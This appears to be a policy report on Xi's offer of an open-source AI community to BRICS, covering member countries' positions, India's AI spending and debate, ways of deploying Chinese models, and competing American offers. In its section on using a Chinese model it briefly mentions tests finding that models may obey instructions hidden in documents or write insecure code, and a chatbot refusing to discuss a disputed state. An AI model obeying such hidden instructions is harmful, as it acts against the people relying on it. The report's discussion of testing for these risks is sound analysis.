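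Despite these ties, Emirati researchers can still use Chinese weights, as they did for K2 Think, which was released during the campus project. Downloading a public file gives the Chinese developer nothing, but joint training would be riskier. If a Chinese company worked on a shared BRICS model in an Emirati data centre with restricted Nvidia chips, Washington could treat this as a way round its export controls and delay the next shipment. Emirati officials therefore have good reason to welcome open models but avoid joint computing projects and perhaps WAICO, whose agreement they had not signed by the time of the summit.

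Saudi Arabia, whose BRICS membership is disputed, is in much the same position. Its data and AI authority has published a version of ALLaM, an Arabic model, and its state-backed company Humain received an American chip authorisation the same size as G42's.

Egypt had not signed either, but it lacks the Emirates' money and supply of chips, so it has more reason to use free models. It has several to choose from in Arabic, including the Gulf models and Karnak, which its own communications ministry backs. The university that made K2 Think has also released Nile-Chat, a family of small open models that can handle Egyptian Arabic in both Arabic and Latin letters. A BRICS community would thus enter a market where Egypt's neighbours are already active, and general Chinese models would have to outperform local ones at the work Egyptian offices need.

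The Chinese company Huawei opened a cloud region, a cluster of data centres that rents out computing, in Cairo in 2024. An Egyptian agency could run an open model there instead of buying servers, and its data could stay in the country. The agency would depend on Huawei for the machines but could later move the same model to another supplier, which is better than depending on one company for both the machines and the model.

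### Indonesia and Ethiopia

Indonesia and Ethiopia both sent ministers to sign the WAICO agreement in July. Both have large populations who speak languages that the big developers serve badly, but of the two, only Indonesia has companies able to serve those speakers better.

Two Indonesian companies, the telecoms operator Indosat and the technology group GoTo, launched Sahabat-AI in November 2024. They further trained open models from Meta and Google on Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese, and released a version with 70 billion parameters in 2025. Indosat has also worked with Nvidia on AI computing. For Indonesia, Chinese models would be one more option alongside American ones it already knows how to adapt. This gives it a comfortable negotiating position and fits Nugraha's advice that emerging economies keep the freedom to combine suppliers and change course.

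Ethiopia has fewer choices. In 2024 its researchers, several of them working abroad, published EthioLLM, a set of models for Amharic, Afan Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya and Ge'ez, and tests for them. The models are far smaller than current general-purpose ones, and a ministry would struggle to run a chatbot on them. The texts and tests are probably more valuable than the models, since a Chinese or Ethiopian team could use both to improve a larger model.

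Good Amharic and Tigrinya text is scarce, and a developer that wants to serve the Horn of Africa needs it. Ethiopia could therefore offer access to public archives in return for published weights and some computing time. It would have to agree on these terms before handing over the archives, because it can't remove the text from a model after training, just as China can't recall the weights after publishing them. The Ethiopian ministry's statement on WAICO contained no such terms.

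The table below leaves out China and India. The third column gives each member's official position or decision closest to the subject of Xi's offer. Most of these predate the offer.

| Member | WAICO agreement | Closest official position | Examples of its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Signed 16 July 2026 | Chaired the 2025 summit that backed open models | Sabiá-7B |
| Russia | Signed 16 July 2026 | Announced its own AI alliance for BRICS in 2024 | GigaChat 3, T-Pro 2.0 |
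| South Africa | Signed 16 July 2026 | Proposed independent evaluation of AI in New Delhi | InkubaLM (non-commercial licence) |
| Indonesia | Signed 16 July 2026 | Sent a coordinating minister to sign | Sahabat-AI |
| Ethiopia | Signed 16 July 2026 | Called WAICO membership a sign of its commitment to AI | EthioLLM |
| Iran | Signed 31 July 2026 | Building a national platform on open-source technology | Dorna |
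| United Arab Emirates | Not among the first 37 | Accepted the Rio language; building an AI campus with American partners | Falcon, Jais, K2-V2 |
| Egypt | Not among the first 37 | Accepted the Rio language | Karnak |

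## India's response and its own AI plans

India had more reason than any other member both to want free models it could adapt and to distrust Chinese ones. It has a large software workforce and 22 officially recognised languages, which the big developers serve unevenly. But Indian and Chinese troops fought a deadly clash on their disputed border in June 2020, and India has restricted Chinese apps and investment since that year.

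### What the government said

India's government does not appear to have taken a public position on the community as of early December 2026. Modi and Xi met on 12 September, the day before Xi made the proposal, and neither side's account of the talks appears to mention AI.

The accounts differ on whether closer ties depend on peace at the border, which matters for joint technology projects. Xi asked for progress on the border and the wider relationship in parallel, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Modi conduct in-depth exchange of views* (2026). *Modi-Xi Meet* (Jacob, 2026), citing the Indian foreign ministry's statement, reports that Modi called peace on the border an "essential basis" for developing ties. An AI project could go ahead during the dispute under Xi's approach, but another clash could stop it under Modi's.

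India's foreign ministry spokesman, Randhir Jaiswal, told reporters two days after Xi's proposal that Modi had raised "India's concerns" and asked for mutual respect, interest and sensitivity, according to The New Indian Express' *Modi raised India's concerns, stressed sensitivity to core issues* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had put more emphasis on the leaders' agreement to be partners rather than rivals, which he called their "most important consensus".

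Modi thanked Xi for China's support during India's year as BRICS chair, according to Open Magazine's *Modi–Xi Talks* (2026), and wished China well as chair in 2027, according to IANS's *PM Modi conveys best wishes for China's BRICS Presidency* (2026). These courtesies don't commit India to any Chinese project.

On the day of the proposal, *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026), in the Hindi daily Jagran, said it remained to be seen whether India would accept. It added that India, for diplomatic reasons, shows little enthusiasm for Chinese technology companies. India may never need to give a formal answer, because Xi didn't ask anyone to sign anything and an Indian engineer can use a public website without the government's approval.

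WAICO did require a decision from India. Before Modi went to China in August 2025 for a Shanghai Cooperation Organisation summit, unnamed Indian officials said India could endorse friendly wording about the planned body without joining it. Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body* cites the Economic Times, an Indian newspaper, for this. At the summit, India and the other members declared that "all countries have equal rights to develop and use artificial intelligence", according to the Indian news site LatestLY. China had made the same point in its 2023 initiative, so India was willing to accept some Chinese ideas on AI governance.

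India did not join the 29 countries that signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* presented this decision as an example of the strategic choices countries now face. The Indian government does not appear to have explained it publicly. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) speculated that India stayed out because of security concerns and its other alignments, and warned that it could lose influence over AI rules as a result.

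India may also have stayed out of WAICO because it prefers to work through the UN. Nine days before the signing, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told a UN meeting in Geneva that the global dialogue on AI governance must take place at the United Nations, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He was praising the meeting he was attending, so this wasn't a direct rejection of WAICO. But this position allows India to decline to join a body outside the UN without criticising China.

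### The February summit

India made its own offer to developing countries seven months before Xi did, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It presented itself there as a voice for countries that the race between the United States and China was leaving behind, according to Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026). After Xi's speech, Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) compared the two offers and called India's a "third way".

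The model for this third way is India's digital public infrastructure. An NDTV opinion article cited Aadhaar for digital identity, UPI for payments between banks, and ONDC, a network for online shops. Companies compete to build services on these shared systems, which makes it harder for one supplier to lock the government in. AI is harder to run this way because a payment system mainly needs common rules and modest computers, while a large language model also needs expensive chips, the best of which come from American companies.

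The summit ended with a non-binding declaration on AI's impact, separate from the BRICS declaration of September. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations backed it, according to Computer Weekly, and both the United States and China were among them. More countries joined later, as the Indian government announced in Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. Two of the summit's results are close to what Xi would propose:

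- a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to basic resources such as computing power, data and models;
- a Global AI Impact Commons, a shared collection of successful uses of AI that other countries can copy.

The Commons would help the Tamil Nadu health department, for example, find out how a hospital in Kenya uses AI to read X-rays, but it wouldn't necessarily provide the model or a computer to run it on. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie, asks whether the Commons would become a useful way of learning across borders or another well-meant international project that few people use. Xi's community faces the same risk, though China has far more models to contribute.

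Open source was also prominent at the summit. *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Mittal, 2026) draws on ten public discussions of it. So when Xi offered open models to BRICS in the same city, he was promoting an idea India already supported, while competing with India's bid to speak for developing countries. Chinese commentators had noticed that bid, and ThePrint found some of them describing India as trying to become a third pole in AI.

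### Spending, chips and home-grown models

In March 2024, India's cabinet approved 103.72 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion at the time) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, the country's domestic AI programme.

| Part of the mission | Crore rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 4,563 | 44% |
| Innovation centre, including home-grown models | 1,971 | 19% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,943 | 19% |
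| Training | 883 | 9% |
| Applications | 689 | 7% |
| Datasets | 200 | 2% |
| Administration | 103 | 1% |
| Safety | 20 | 0.2% |

The government has spent the money slowly. Its revised estimates were about 170 crore rupees for the first financial year and 800 crore for the second, and it budgeted 1,000 crore for the year to March 2027. That would bring the total to about a fifth of the plan after three of the five years.

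Private companies buy the AI chips and the government subsidises the rent, so slow spending doesn't necessarily mean there are few chips. By early 2026 the scheme covered about 38,000 AI chips, and the government planned to add 20,000. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies could rent one for an average of about 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) an hour.

At that price, renting the sixteen chips needed to run Kimi K3 at 4 bits would cost about 9.1 million rupees ($100,000) a year, compared with about $420,000 at $3 an hour. The real saving would be smaller because the newest chips cost more than the average, but India can clearly run large open models more cheaply than most BRICS members. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that publishing weights passes the cost of computing to the countries that use them, and India has already arranged to pay part of that cost.

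The mission also supports Indian models. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, received subsidised chips in 2025 and presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights at the February summit. It said it had trained both from scratch. In March it published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. At 4 bits per weight, the larger model takes up about 53 gigabytes, so it fits on a single data-centre chip. BharatGen, a publicly funded group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, presented a 17-billion-weight model for India's official languages.

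These models are far smaller than the leading Chinese ones. Kimi K3 has about 27 times as many weights as Sarvam's larger model. A smaller model that works well in Tamil may still be the better choice for a government helpline, while a larger Chinese one would probably do better at difficult programming. In 2025, Sarvam built Sarvam-M by adapting an open model from the French company Mistral.

AIKosh, which the Indian government opened in March 2025, is a national counterpart to the website Xi may have had in mind. It offers thousands of datasets and a few hundred models. If China wanted a BRICS community that it didn't run alone, linking AIKosh to a Chinese site would be an easy first step.

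### American partners

India does much of its advanced technology work with the United States. It was a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 and belongs to the Quad, a grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia that also works on critical technologies. On 20 February 2026, during the AI summit, India joined Pax Silica, the American-led arrangement on AI supply chains. Pax Silica is a political declaration and does not stop an Indian company from downloading Qwen. However, its members aim to keep sensitive technology and infrastructure out of the hands of "countries of concern", and a Chinese-run data centre would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

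American companies are also investing heavily in India. In late 2025 Google announced $15 billion of investment over five years, mainly for a data-centre hub, and Microsoft announced $17.5 billion over four. The combined sum is about 26 times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. The Carnegie essays warn that rapidly expanding data centres would strain India's water, energy and electricity grid, and recommend setting conditions before companies build.

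India has reasons to worry about this dependence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped India's imports of advanced AI chips, although the Trump administration scrapped it in May. That July, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the company, although no Indian or American law required the suspension. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services within days. By July 2026, according to IAPP, Anthropic had been forced to cut off foreign access to its latest models, which critics said could undermine Washington's efforts to sell American AI abroad.

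India could work on open-source AI with the United States as well as with China. For *Democratizing AI*, a Stimson Center event on open-source AI, the organisers suggested combining American infrastructure and research with India's engineers and scale.

### The Indian debate

The best summary of Indian press reaction comes from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng, 2026) describes three Indian articles. The newspaper has an interest in showing that Indians took the offer seriously, but the summary does include the objections.

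The Indian Express saw the proposal as giving developing countries another option besides the closed systems of large American companies. It considered this relevant to India, which wants wider access to computing power, data and models and is also paying for its own. Shared BRICS models or cloud services would therefore supplement the IndiaAI Mission.

The three practical arguments for joining are price, local adaptation and bargaining power. The price argument is weakest for ordinary users, because American companies have been giving away paid plans in India. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering a free year of its cheapest paid plan, and Google gave customers of the telecoms company Jio eighteen months of its premium AI plan. Software companies that pay for every request have more to gain. An Indian company that can run Qwen itself can also use that alternative as leverage when it negotiates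 with OpenAI or Google.

The Hindu made a more political case in an editorial on 15 September, summarised in BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *AI Cooperation*. It argued that open-source cooperation could reduce dependence on unpredictable American policy, and that spreading AI tools for defence required wide, low-cost collaboration. The second argument is strong if the tools find software flaws, since Indian hospitals and banks must fix those flaws whether or not their government trusts China. The editorial also noted that Modi had warned BRICS against using technology and minerals as weapons. He could have meant either the United States or China, whose export controls on rare-earth magnets disrupted production at Indian carmakers in 2025.

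The Times of India was more cautious than the Indian Express, and suggested that Chinese-led platforms could create security problems and technological dependence. Sagar Vishnoi, co-founder of the Indian think tank Future Shift Labs, had raised the concern about dependence in more general terms a day before Xi's proposal. According to Deng's summary, *Can BRICS write its own AI playbook, without the West?* (Vishnoi, 2026) argued that India would not become sovereign merely by replacing Western cloud and technology suppliers with suppliers from elsewhere.

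That is true of suppliers, but an Indian company that already has a copy of Qwen can keep using it whatever happens to Alibaba. It would depend on China only for the next version.

Deng quoted two Chinese analysts who disagreed about how quickly cooperation could begin. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, thought open models were among the easiest places to start. He said India is strong in software but weaker in infrastructure and manufacturing, so its developers could adapt existing models for uses such as healthcare and factories instead of starting from scratch. Hu Zhiyong, a professor at Zhejiang International Studies University, doubted cooperation would produce concrete projects soon. He cited the gap in technical ability, political mistrust and India's frequent security reviews of Chinese technology and investment.

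Xiang was talking mostly about what developers could do, and Hu about cooperation between the two countries. Developers don't have to wait for the governments, so both could be right.

### Three ways to use a Chinese model

Whether the security objection is sound depends on where the model runs and who runs it. Suppose the Tamil Nadu health department wants to use a Chinese model to summarise patient records in Tamil.

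The department could download the weights and run them on Indian machines, so it would keep its records. On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said India would host DeepSeek's open models on Indian servers to address privacy concerns. Krutrim, an Indian AI company, put DeepSeek models on its own cloud within days.

India's restrictions on Chinese apps and investment barely restrict Indian companies' use of Chinese open-source AI models. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the government block public access to online material on security grounds, so it could block a download site, but not the copies companies already had. The investment rules don't apply because downloading a model involves no Chinese investment.

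The model itself still carries some risk. CEPA, an American think tank, noted that a model can be open to modification and still have built-in bias. Indian users found in early 2025 that DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. Tests of Chinese models have also found that a model may write insecure code or obey instructions hidden in a document. The department would need to test the model in Tamil, run it without an internet connection and have a doctor check its summaries. It should also refuse any download that includes unfamiliar program code, because code can do harm that a file of numbers can't do by itself.

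The department could instead use a service hosted in China. It would need no chips of its own, but the records would leave India, the Chinese company could change the model or end the service, and Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. In January 2025 India's finance ministry told its staff not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices because they could endanger confidential documents. The instruction applied only to that ministry and covered both American and Chinese services.

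India does not appear to have banned DeepSeek's app for the general public, but it could do so quickly. In June 2020, two weeks after the border clash, it blocked TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps under Section 69A, and by the end of that year it had blocked more than 200. Either New Delhi or Beijing could therefore cut off an Indian hospital that relied on a Chinese-hosted service. Once the main provisions of India's 2023 data protection law take effect in 2027, the government will also be able to forbid transfers of personal data to countries it names.

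The third possibility is a cloud run by a Chinese company, perhaps through the digital platform that Xi proposed separately. It might offer large models and cheap computing together. But the operator would control the machines that stored the department's records and ran its other software, and moving everything elsewhere could take months. Putting the servers in Chennai would keep the data in India, but the operator would still control them.

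India's rules are strictest on cloud computing. Government departments are supposed to buy cloud services from providers approved by the IT ministry, and the data must stay in India. Since 2020 India has required companies from countries that share its land border, including China, to obtain security clearance before bidding for public contracts. Most direct investment from those countries also needs government approval. India has relaxed the investment rule for small stakes that give no control, but a Chinese company building its own data centre wouldn't qualify. Alibaba closed its Indian data centre in 2024, so private customers also have fewer Chinese options than before.

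| | Downloaded weights on Indian machines | Service hosted in China | Chinese-run cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | The department or its Indian host | The Chinese provider | The Chinese operator |
| Who can stop it | The department or its Indian host | The provider, Beijing or New Delhi | The operator, Beijing or New Delhi |
| Main Indian restriction | None on use; the download site could be blocked | Blocking powers; the finance ministry's ban for its staff | Approval of cloud providers, security clearance and investment rules |
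| Main remaining risk | Bias, insecure code, hidden flaws | Loss of data and sudden cut-off | Control over the department's wider systems |

The Times of India's objection is therefore strong against Chinese services and clouds, but much weaker against published weights. Indian developers can already get those weights without a BRICS community. To give them a reason to take part, China would have to add something they lack, such as good test results in Indian languages, the training data behind a model or a say in how developers change it. Indian engineers could use the test results and training data without trusting whoever runs the site.

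## After the summit: follow-up and the dispute over China's aims

News searches in Chinese and English up to early December, nearly twelve weeks after Xi's speech, found no launch, host or ministry plan for the community. China has a fair record of opening the BRICS projects it announces, so the lack of news doesn't mean it has dropped this one. But people who disagree about China's aims have had no rules, users or budget to examine.

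### An autumn without a launch

The annual World Internet Conference, held in Wuzhen, China, in early November, was an obvious occasion to launch the community. Its theme was open source, and it drew about 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions. The organisers gave open source its own exhibition hall and a panel at the main forum. Yet neither People's Daily's summary of the conference nor Xinhua's Chinese-language one mentions a BRICS community. Chinese state media would be unlikely to omit the launch of something Xi had promised in person, even when summarising four days of meetings.

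The conference showed that Chinese companies were still releasing models after the October draft of the export controls. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, exhibited Hy4 preview, a large model that it had open-sourced on release. One model is weak evidence of how officials will treat the largest future ones.

Alibaba's platform, ModelScope, was in the exhibition hall too. *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, calls it "China's largest AI open-source community" and describes its workspace in Hangzhou, where 249 people run one-person businesses, nearly all of them in AI. Xinhua therefore already uses "community" in English for a company's platform, which fits the view that Xi meant a section of a website. The Hangzhou workspace shows that such a platform can also have physical premises.

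Other meetings were less suitable for a launch. The annual BRICS industrial forum in Xiamen took place in May, before the summit. China also hosted APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic group, in Shenzhen in 2026, but only three BRICS members (China, Indonesia and Russia) belong to it.

On 27 November the Chinese executive Deng Nan, a vice-president of the software company MatrixOrigin, told Sber's annual conference in Russia that it was very important to set up a system through which BRICS countries could work together and learn how to build an AI economy. Sputnik's report of his remarks does not mention Xi's offer. Deng does not speak for the government, but he described BRICS cooperation on AI as something that still had to be created.

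### The 2027 chairmanship

China may be saving the launch for 2027, when it chairs BRICS. Hosts like to have something new to launch, and a platform that started in December 2026 would no longer be new by the 2027 summit. On 12 September, Xi said that China would use the chairmanship to build consensus and plan for the future with all parties, according to IANS's *Together, we will usher in third golden decade of BRICS cooperation* (2026). This statement is typical of an incoming chair and includes no AI project.

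Most of the detail comes from people outside the government. In Xinhua's *China's 2027 BRICS chairmanship to further deepen cooperation, says expert* (2026), Farhana Paruk, a China-Africa specialist in Cape Town, expected more dialogue on AI governance, funds for start-ups, standards for the digital economy and shared testbeds where developers can try out their systems. She also saw plenty of room for work on AI skills. BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *China’s 2027 BRICS presidency expected to prioritize local-currency payments, AI, clean energy* has a very similar list in its headline. According to the same platform's summary of the Japan Times report, Chinese state media had suggested a focus on AI, the digital economy and green development.

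These forecasts are plausible, since AI has been on the agenda of every recent BRICS summit, but they are not a published programme. A testbed would be the item on Paruk's list most useful to the community, because members could check how a Chinese model handles Amharic or Portuguese before any ministry relied on it.

### What became of earlier pledges

Several earlier Chinese promises to BRICS have left enough of a trail to follow.

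| Pledge | When Xi or China announced it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation base for industry | 2020 | Established in Xiamen the same year |
| China-BRICS AI centre | October 2024 | Operation base opened in Shanghai in January 2025 |
| Centre for industrial competencies | October 2024 | Opening reported in September 2025 |
| "Golden Egret" scholarship | July 2025 | First course began in August 2025 |

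China tends to open the projects it announces within a year. The AI centre's base opened on 3 January 2025, about ten weeks after the Kazan summit, as the Shanghai government's *Shanghai unveils initiatives to bolster artificial intelligence* (2025) described. The scholarship took 52 days. By early December, the open-source community had already taken longer than both, but it could open as late as August 2027 and still match the centre for industrial competencies.

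It is harder to find out what other members got from these projects. The clearest case is the scholarship, which China announced at the Rio summit to train people in industry and telecommunications. According to the call for applicants to the 2026 programme, the first course ran for 30 days and had 30 participants from 22 countries, including officials, industry specialists and academics. BRICS has far fewer members than that, so China evidently invited partners or other guests. A month is long enough to teach something practical, but at 30 people a course, China would need 167 courses to fill the 5,000 AI training places it promised developing countries in July, or about 33 a year for five years.

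The AI centre's publicly reported work mostly concerns Chinese companies. In July 2025 it launched an enterprise committee, whose first main product was a guide for AI companies expanding abroad. The Shanghai Municipal Government reported that Wei Liang, of a research academy under China's industry ministry, said the guide was meant to "better guide the global expansion of AI enterprises". An Ethiopian start-up could perhaps use the guide to sell in China, but many more Chinese companies have AI products ready to export.

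The largest figures are for the Xiamen base, which by May 2026 had helped arrange 138 projects with a combined investment of more than 62 billion yuan ($8.6 billion), or about $62 million per project, according to Chinascope's *China Hosts BRICS Industrial Forum, Promotes Manufacturing and AI Cooperation*, which summarises a Xinhua report. Such totals can include money promised but not spent, as well as factories in China that do little for other BRICS countries. A list of projects by country, with the sums spent, would make the figure much more informative.

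The Xiamen meetings also help explain where the September offers came from. According to *BRICS Forum in Xiamen Seals 14 Industry Deals* (Zhu, 2025), companies signed 14 industrial projects at the 2025 forum, and officials reported progress on centres for AI, digital ecosystems and industrial competence. All three resemble projects Xi announced in Kazan, so at least part of each new list of offers seems to continue earlier work.

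At the 2026 forum, an industry coalition and several large companies launched an initiative on intelligent manufacturing, according to the Fujian government (2026). It followed earlier BRICS work on building smart factories together and aligning technical standards, which closely resembles what Xi offered under the same heading in September. When he promised help "through implementing the initiative", he may have meant this one, then less than four months old. China also set up a network of partner cities at the forum, and the first ten cities came from only five countries. If a project this undemanding began with so few countries, an AI community might also begin with a minority of members.

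None of these records shows whether people in other BRICS countries used a Chinese project heavily. What happens a year after the community opens will matter more than the opening date. Useful signs would include models uploaded from outside China, user corrections that developers accept, and former trainees who maintain a working system.

### What China wants from it

Observers have explained the offer as a public good for poorer countries, a way to win customers, a bid to shape AI rules, and a response to American restrictions. Chinese scholars accept more than one of these explanations. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, appeared two months before Xi's speech. Its Chinese edition lists three forces behind AI cooperation among BRICS countries: economic development, greater global influence, and escape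 from the technological restraints and rule-making monopoly of developed countries. Observers disagree mainly over how much each aim matters and what China will do when the aims conflict.

The official account is that China is sharing a valuable technology with countries that can't afford to develop it. Experts in China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) credit BRICS with defending the interests of the Global South and helping to close the digital divide. The best evidence for this account is that the models are free and China can't take them back. A clinic that downloads one under a permissive licence owes nothing in return, unlike recipients of most development aid. But the companies that made the models had commercial reasons to release them, and the Chinese state itself has promised to add only courses, cooperation and a place to find the files, not computers.

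Chinese sources also support the commercial explanation of China's aims. The October commentary in China Today that suggested financing from development banks says BRICS cooperation can bring Chinese technology, products and know-how to a larger market across the Global South. The AI centre's guide for exporters also suggests a commercial aim. Several speakers at Wuzhen thought that, now that basic models are easier to get, competition was spreading to computing power, developer tools, products for particular industries, and services. A company can give away its model and charge for all of these. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, told the conference that AI can spread widely only if it is open source. He may well believe this, but Alibaba also has a commercial interest in the spread of AI because it sells cloud computing.

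Free weights can enrich competitors, which complicates the commercial explanation. An Indonesian bank can download Qwen and run it on an American cloud with Nvidia chips, and Alibaba earns nothing. To profit reliably, Chinese companies would need the community to steer users towards Chinese clouds, chips or paid support. The "open ecosystem" and cloud platform in Xi's speech could allow this, but he didn't announce any requirement to use Chinese products or services.

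A third group of observers gives more weight to rules, which China openly says it wants a larger part in writing. WAICO gives it a forum for technical standards, and China's 2024 UN resolution showed that it can gather support there for its language on AI. The community could help China less visibly. If its operator required every model to pass a particular safety test before appearing on the site, developers in Brazil and South Africa would start preparing for that test, hospitals would ask for the results, and it could become a common standard without a vote by any government. However, Xi didn't propose a test, and members could answer a Chinese draft by quoting the Rio statement on the role of UN agencies.

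Much of the foreign press saw the proposal as a move against the United States. Jagran's headline called it Xi's answer to Trump's restrictions, and Journal du Net's *La Chine propose la création d'une "zone d'intelligence artificielle open source"* (2026) described cooperation in opposition to Western models. 商傳媒 cited another outlet's view that Beijing was trying to build cheaper AI tools as an alternative to American technology.

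China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has made the bluntest official complaint of this kind. According to 商傳媒, he criticised blacklists, closed-source systems and technology restrictions, and said they could break up the global AI supply chain and widen the gap between countries. Chen runs China's main civilian intelligence service, so his interest in the subject goes well beyond development aid.

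He has a point about supply chains, since a Russian or Iranian laboratory that can't buy Nvidia chips falls behind no matter which models it downloads. But he grouped blacklists with closed models, which are quite different. A blacklist is a government order that stops a sale, while a closed model is a product whose maker keeps the weights. Egypt can rent a closed American model today, and Alibaba and ByteDance sell closed models of their own. Official Chinese commentary has also supported limiting access to the strongest functions of advanced models. If the October draft becomes law, China will have its own list of technologies that can't be exported without permission, and Chen's argument about fragmentation would apply to that list too.

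### The American offer

The United States is courting many of the same governments, mainly by selling them complete systems. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips and data centres, data systems, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees, feasibility studies and political risk insurance. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, said the United States should export AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

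For a ministry without computers, this could be a more complete offer than Xi's because it includes chips. But the ministry would have to buy the package, and a loan would only spread the cost over several years. Companies also have more reason to design packages for the Emirates than for Ethiopia.

American companies publish open-weight models too. In August 2025 OpenAI released two under the Apache 2.0 licence. The larger has 117 billion weights, compressed enough to run on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A ministry that downloads it gets the same permanent rights as it would with a Chinese model under that licence. So whether a ministry runs a downloaded model or buys a service often matters more than which country the supplier comes from.

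| | Chinese open-weight model run locally | American export package | American open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | No charge for most users; the ministry pays for computers and staff | A commercial price, possibly with an American government loan or guarantee | No charge for most users; the ministry pays for computers and staff |
| Control | The ministry | Depends on the contract; the supplier usually runs closed models | The ministry |
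| Conditions | The licence; Beijing may limit future releases | The contract and American export rules, which can include security and reporting duties | The licence; the ministry may still need American permission to buy chips |
| What the ministry keeps | The weights and its own improved version | Hardware it has bought; access to a closed model ends with the contract | The weights and its own improved version |

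The conditions can include security and reporting duties, which the Emirati company G42 accepted in its chip deal in return for hardware that China can't match in quality or quantity. G42 will own the chips but will need Washington's approval again to buy the next generation.

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain arrangement, doesn't give its members chips or models, though joining may make American companies and officials more willing to deal with them. The Emirates joined in January 2026, and India joined a month later. The texts of Pax Silica and the WAICO agreement don't require a country to choose between them, but neither the Emirates nor India had signed the WAICO agreement when the BRICS leaders met in New Delhi, and none of the seven BRICS members that had signed it belongs to Pax Silica.

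Fear of American retaliation may be one reason. The day before Xi proposed the community, 商傳媒 reported that Singapore, a member of Pax Silica, planned to join WAICO and that experts worried the United States might respond with technology sanctions. In July 2025, Trump had threatened an extra 10 per cent tariff on countries that aligned with what he called the anti-American policies of BRICS. A government might reasonably decide that it is safer to download Qwen quietly than to attend the opening of a Chinese platform.

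American officials have set out their position on China's wider AI diplomacy. The Action Plan told agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies and called for more American open models, partly because these could become global standards. At India's AI summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that countries could gain independence by owning and using the best technology, and presented American exports as a way to do so. Washington also announced a Tech Corps, a branch of the Peace Corps whose volunteers would go to partner countries to help them use American AI. It is the nearest American equivalent to China's training courses, which trainees usually travel to China to attend.

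These statements came before Xi's proposal. The October 2026 order for federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products came a month after the proposal, but it concerned security inside the American government. The order may still influence other countries, since a ministry that shares data with American agencies could worry about using software those agencies have banned.

The two offers will probably compete directly in Egypt, among other places. At the end of August, 商傳媒 reported that the United States was mobilising its technology companies there to counter Huawei's plans for AI data centres. Egyptian officials can use each side's interest to get a better price from the other, as long as they keep their data and applications portable.

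### Which account fits the evidence

Permissive licences are weak evidence for any one account of China's aims. A donor would choose them to help users, a cloud company to attract customers, and a government competing with the United States to draw people away from closed American models. Other features of the community would be better evidence.

| What to look for | Account it would support | Evidence by early December 2026 |
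|---|---|---|
| American open models on the site, on equal terms | Public good | None yet |
| Emirati, Indian and Russian models, but no American ones | Counter to the United States | None yet |
| Tools that work best on Chinese clouds or chips | Markets | None for the community; the AI centre's first guide was for exporters |
| Compulsory tests or formats that Chinese bodies wrote | Influence over rules | None for the community; standards are among WAICO's functions |
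| Members who can overrule the Chinese operator | Public good | Xi did not offer this |
| Free computing time on any supplier's machines | Public good | Xi did not offer this |

The treatment of American models would be an especially good test of China's aims because including them would be easy. OpenAI's and Meta's open models are already on the internet, and an operator that wanted to help an Egyptian hospital find the best Arabic model would list them beside Qwen and Falcon. Leaving them out would save almost no work and would suggest that competing with the United States mattered more than helping users. The operator could have an innocent reason for the omission, such as a Chinese rule on content, but it could then disclose that reason.

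Shared governance is harder to interpret, because China could give members seats on a board and still control the site through its budget and staff. A better sign that members share control would be a board decision that went against the operator's interest, such as letting an Indian cloud company offer one-click hosting for every Chinese model.

So far, BRICS projects provide the most direct evidence for the commercial account. The Xiamen base sought Chinese suppliers for BRICS markets, the AI centre helped companies expand abroad, and a state magazine described the larger market as a benefit to China. Buyers could also benefit, but a commercial motive makes Chinese-only hosting or paid Chinese services more likely than a neutral public library of models.

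China's actions after the summit lend more support to the rules account. In November its legislature ratified the WAICO agreement, and the commerce ministry had already promised easier exports for WAICO members' training and joint rule-making. Over the same weeks China said almost nothing new about the community and named no host for it, although a few web pages on ModelScope would have been enough to start it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ratification needed only a vote on a finished text, but it still suggests that WAICO was the higher priority.

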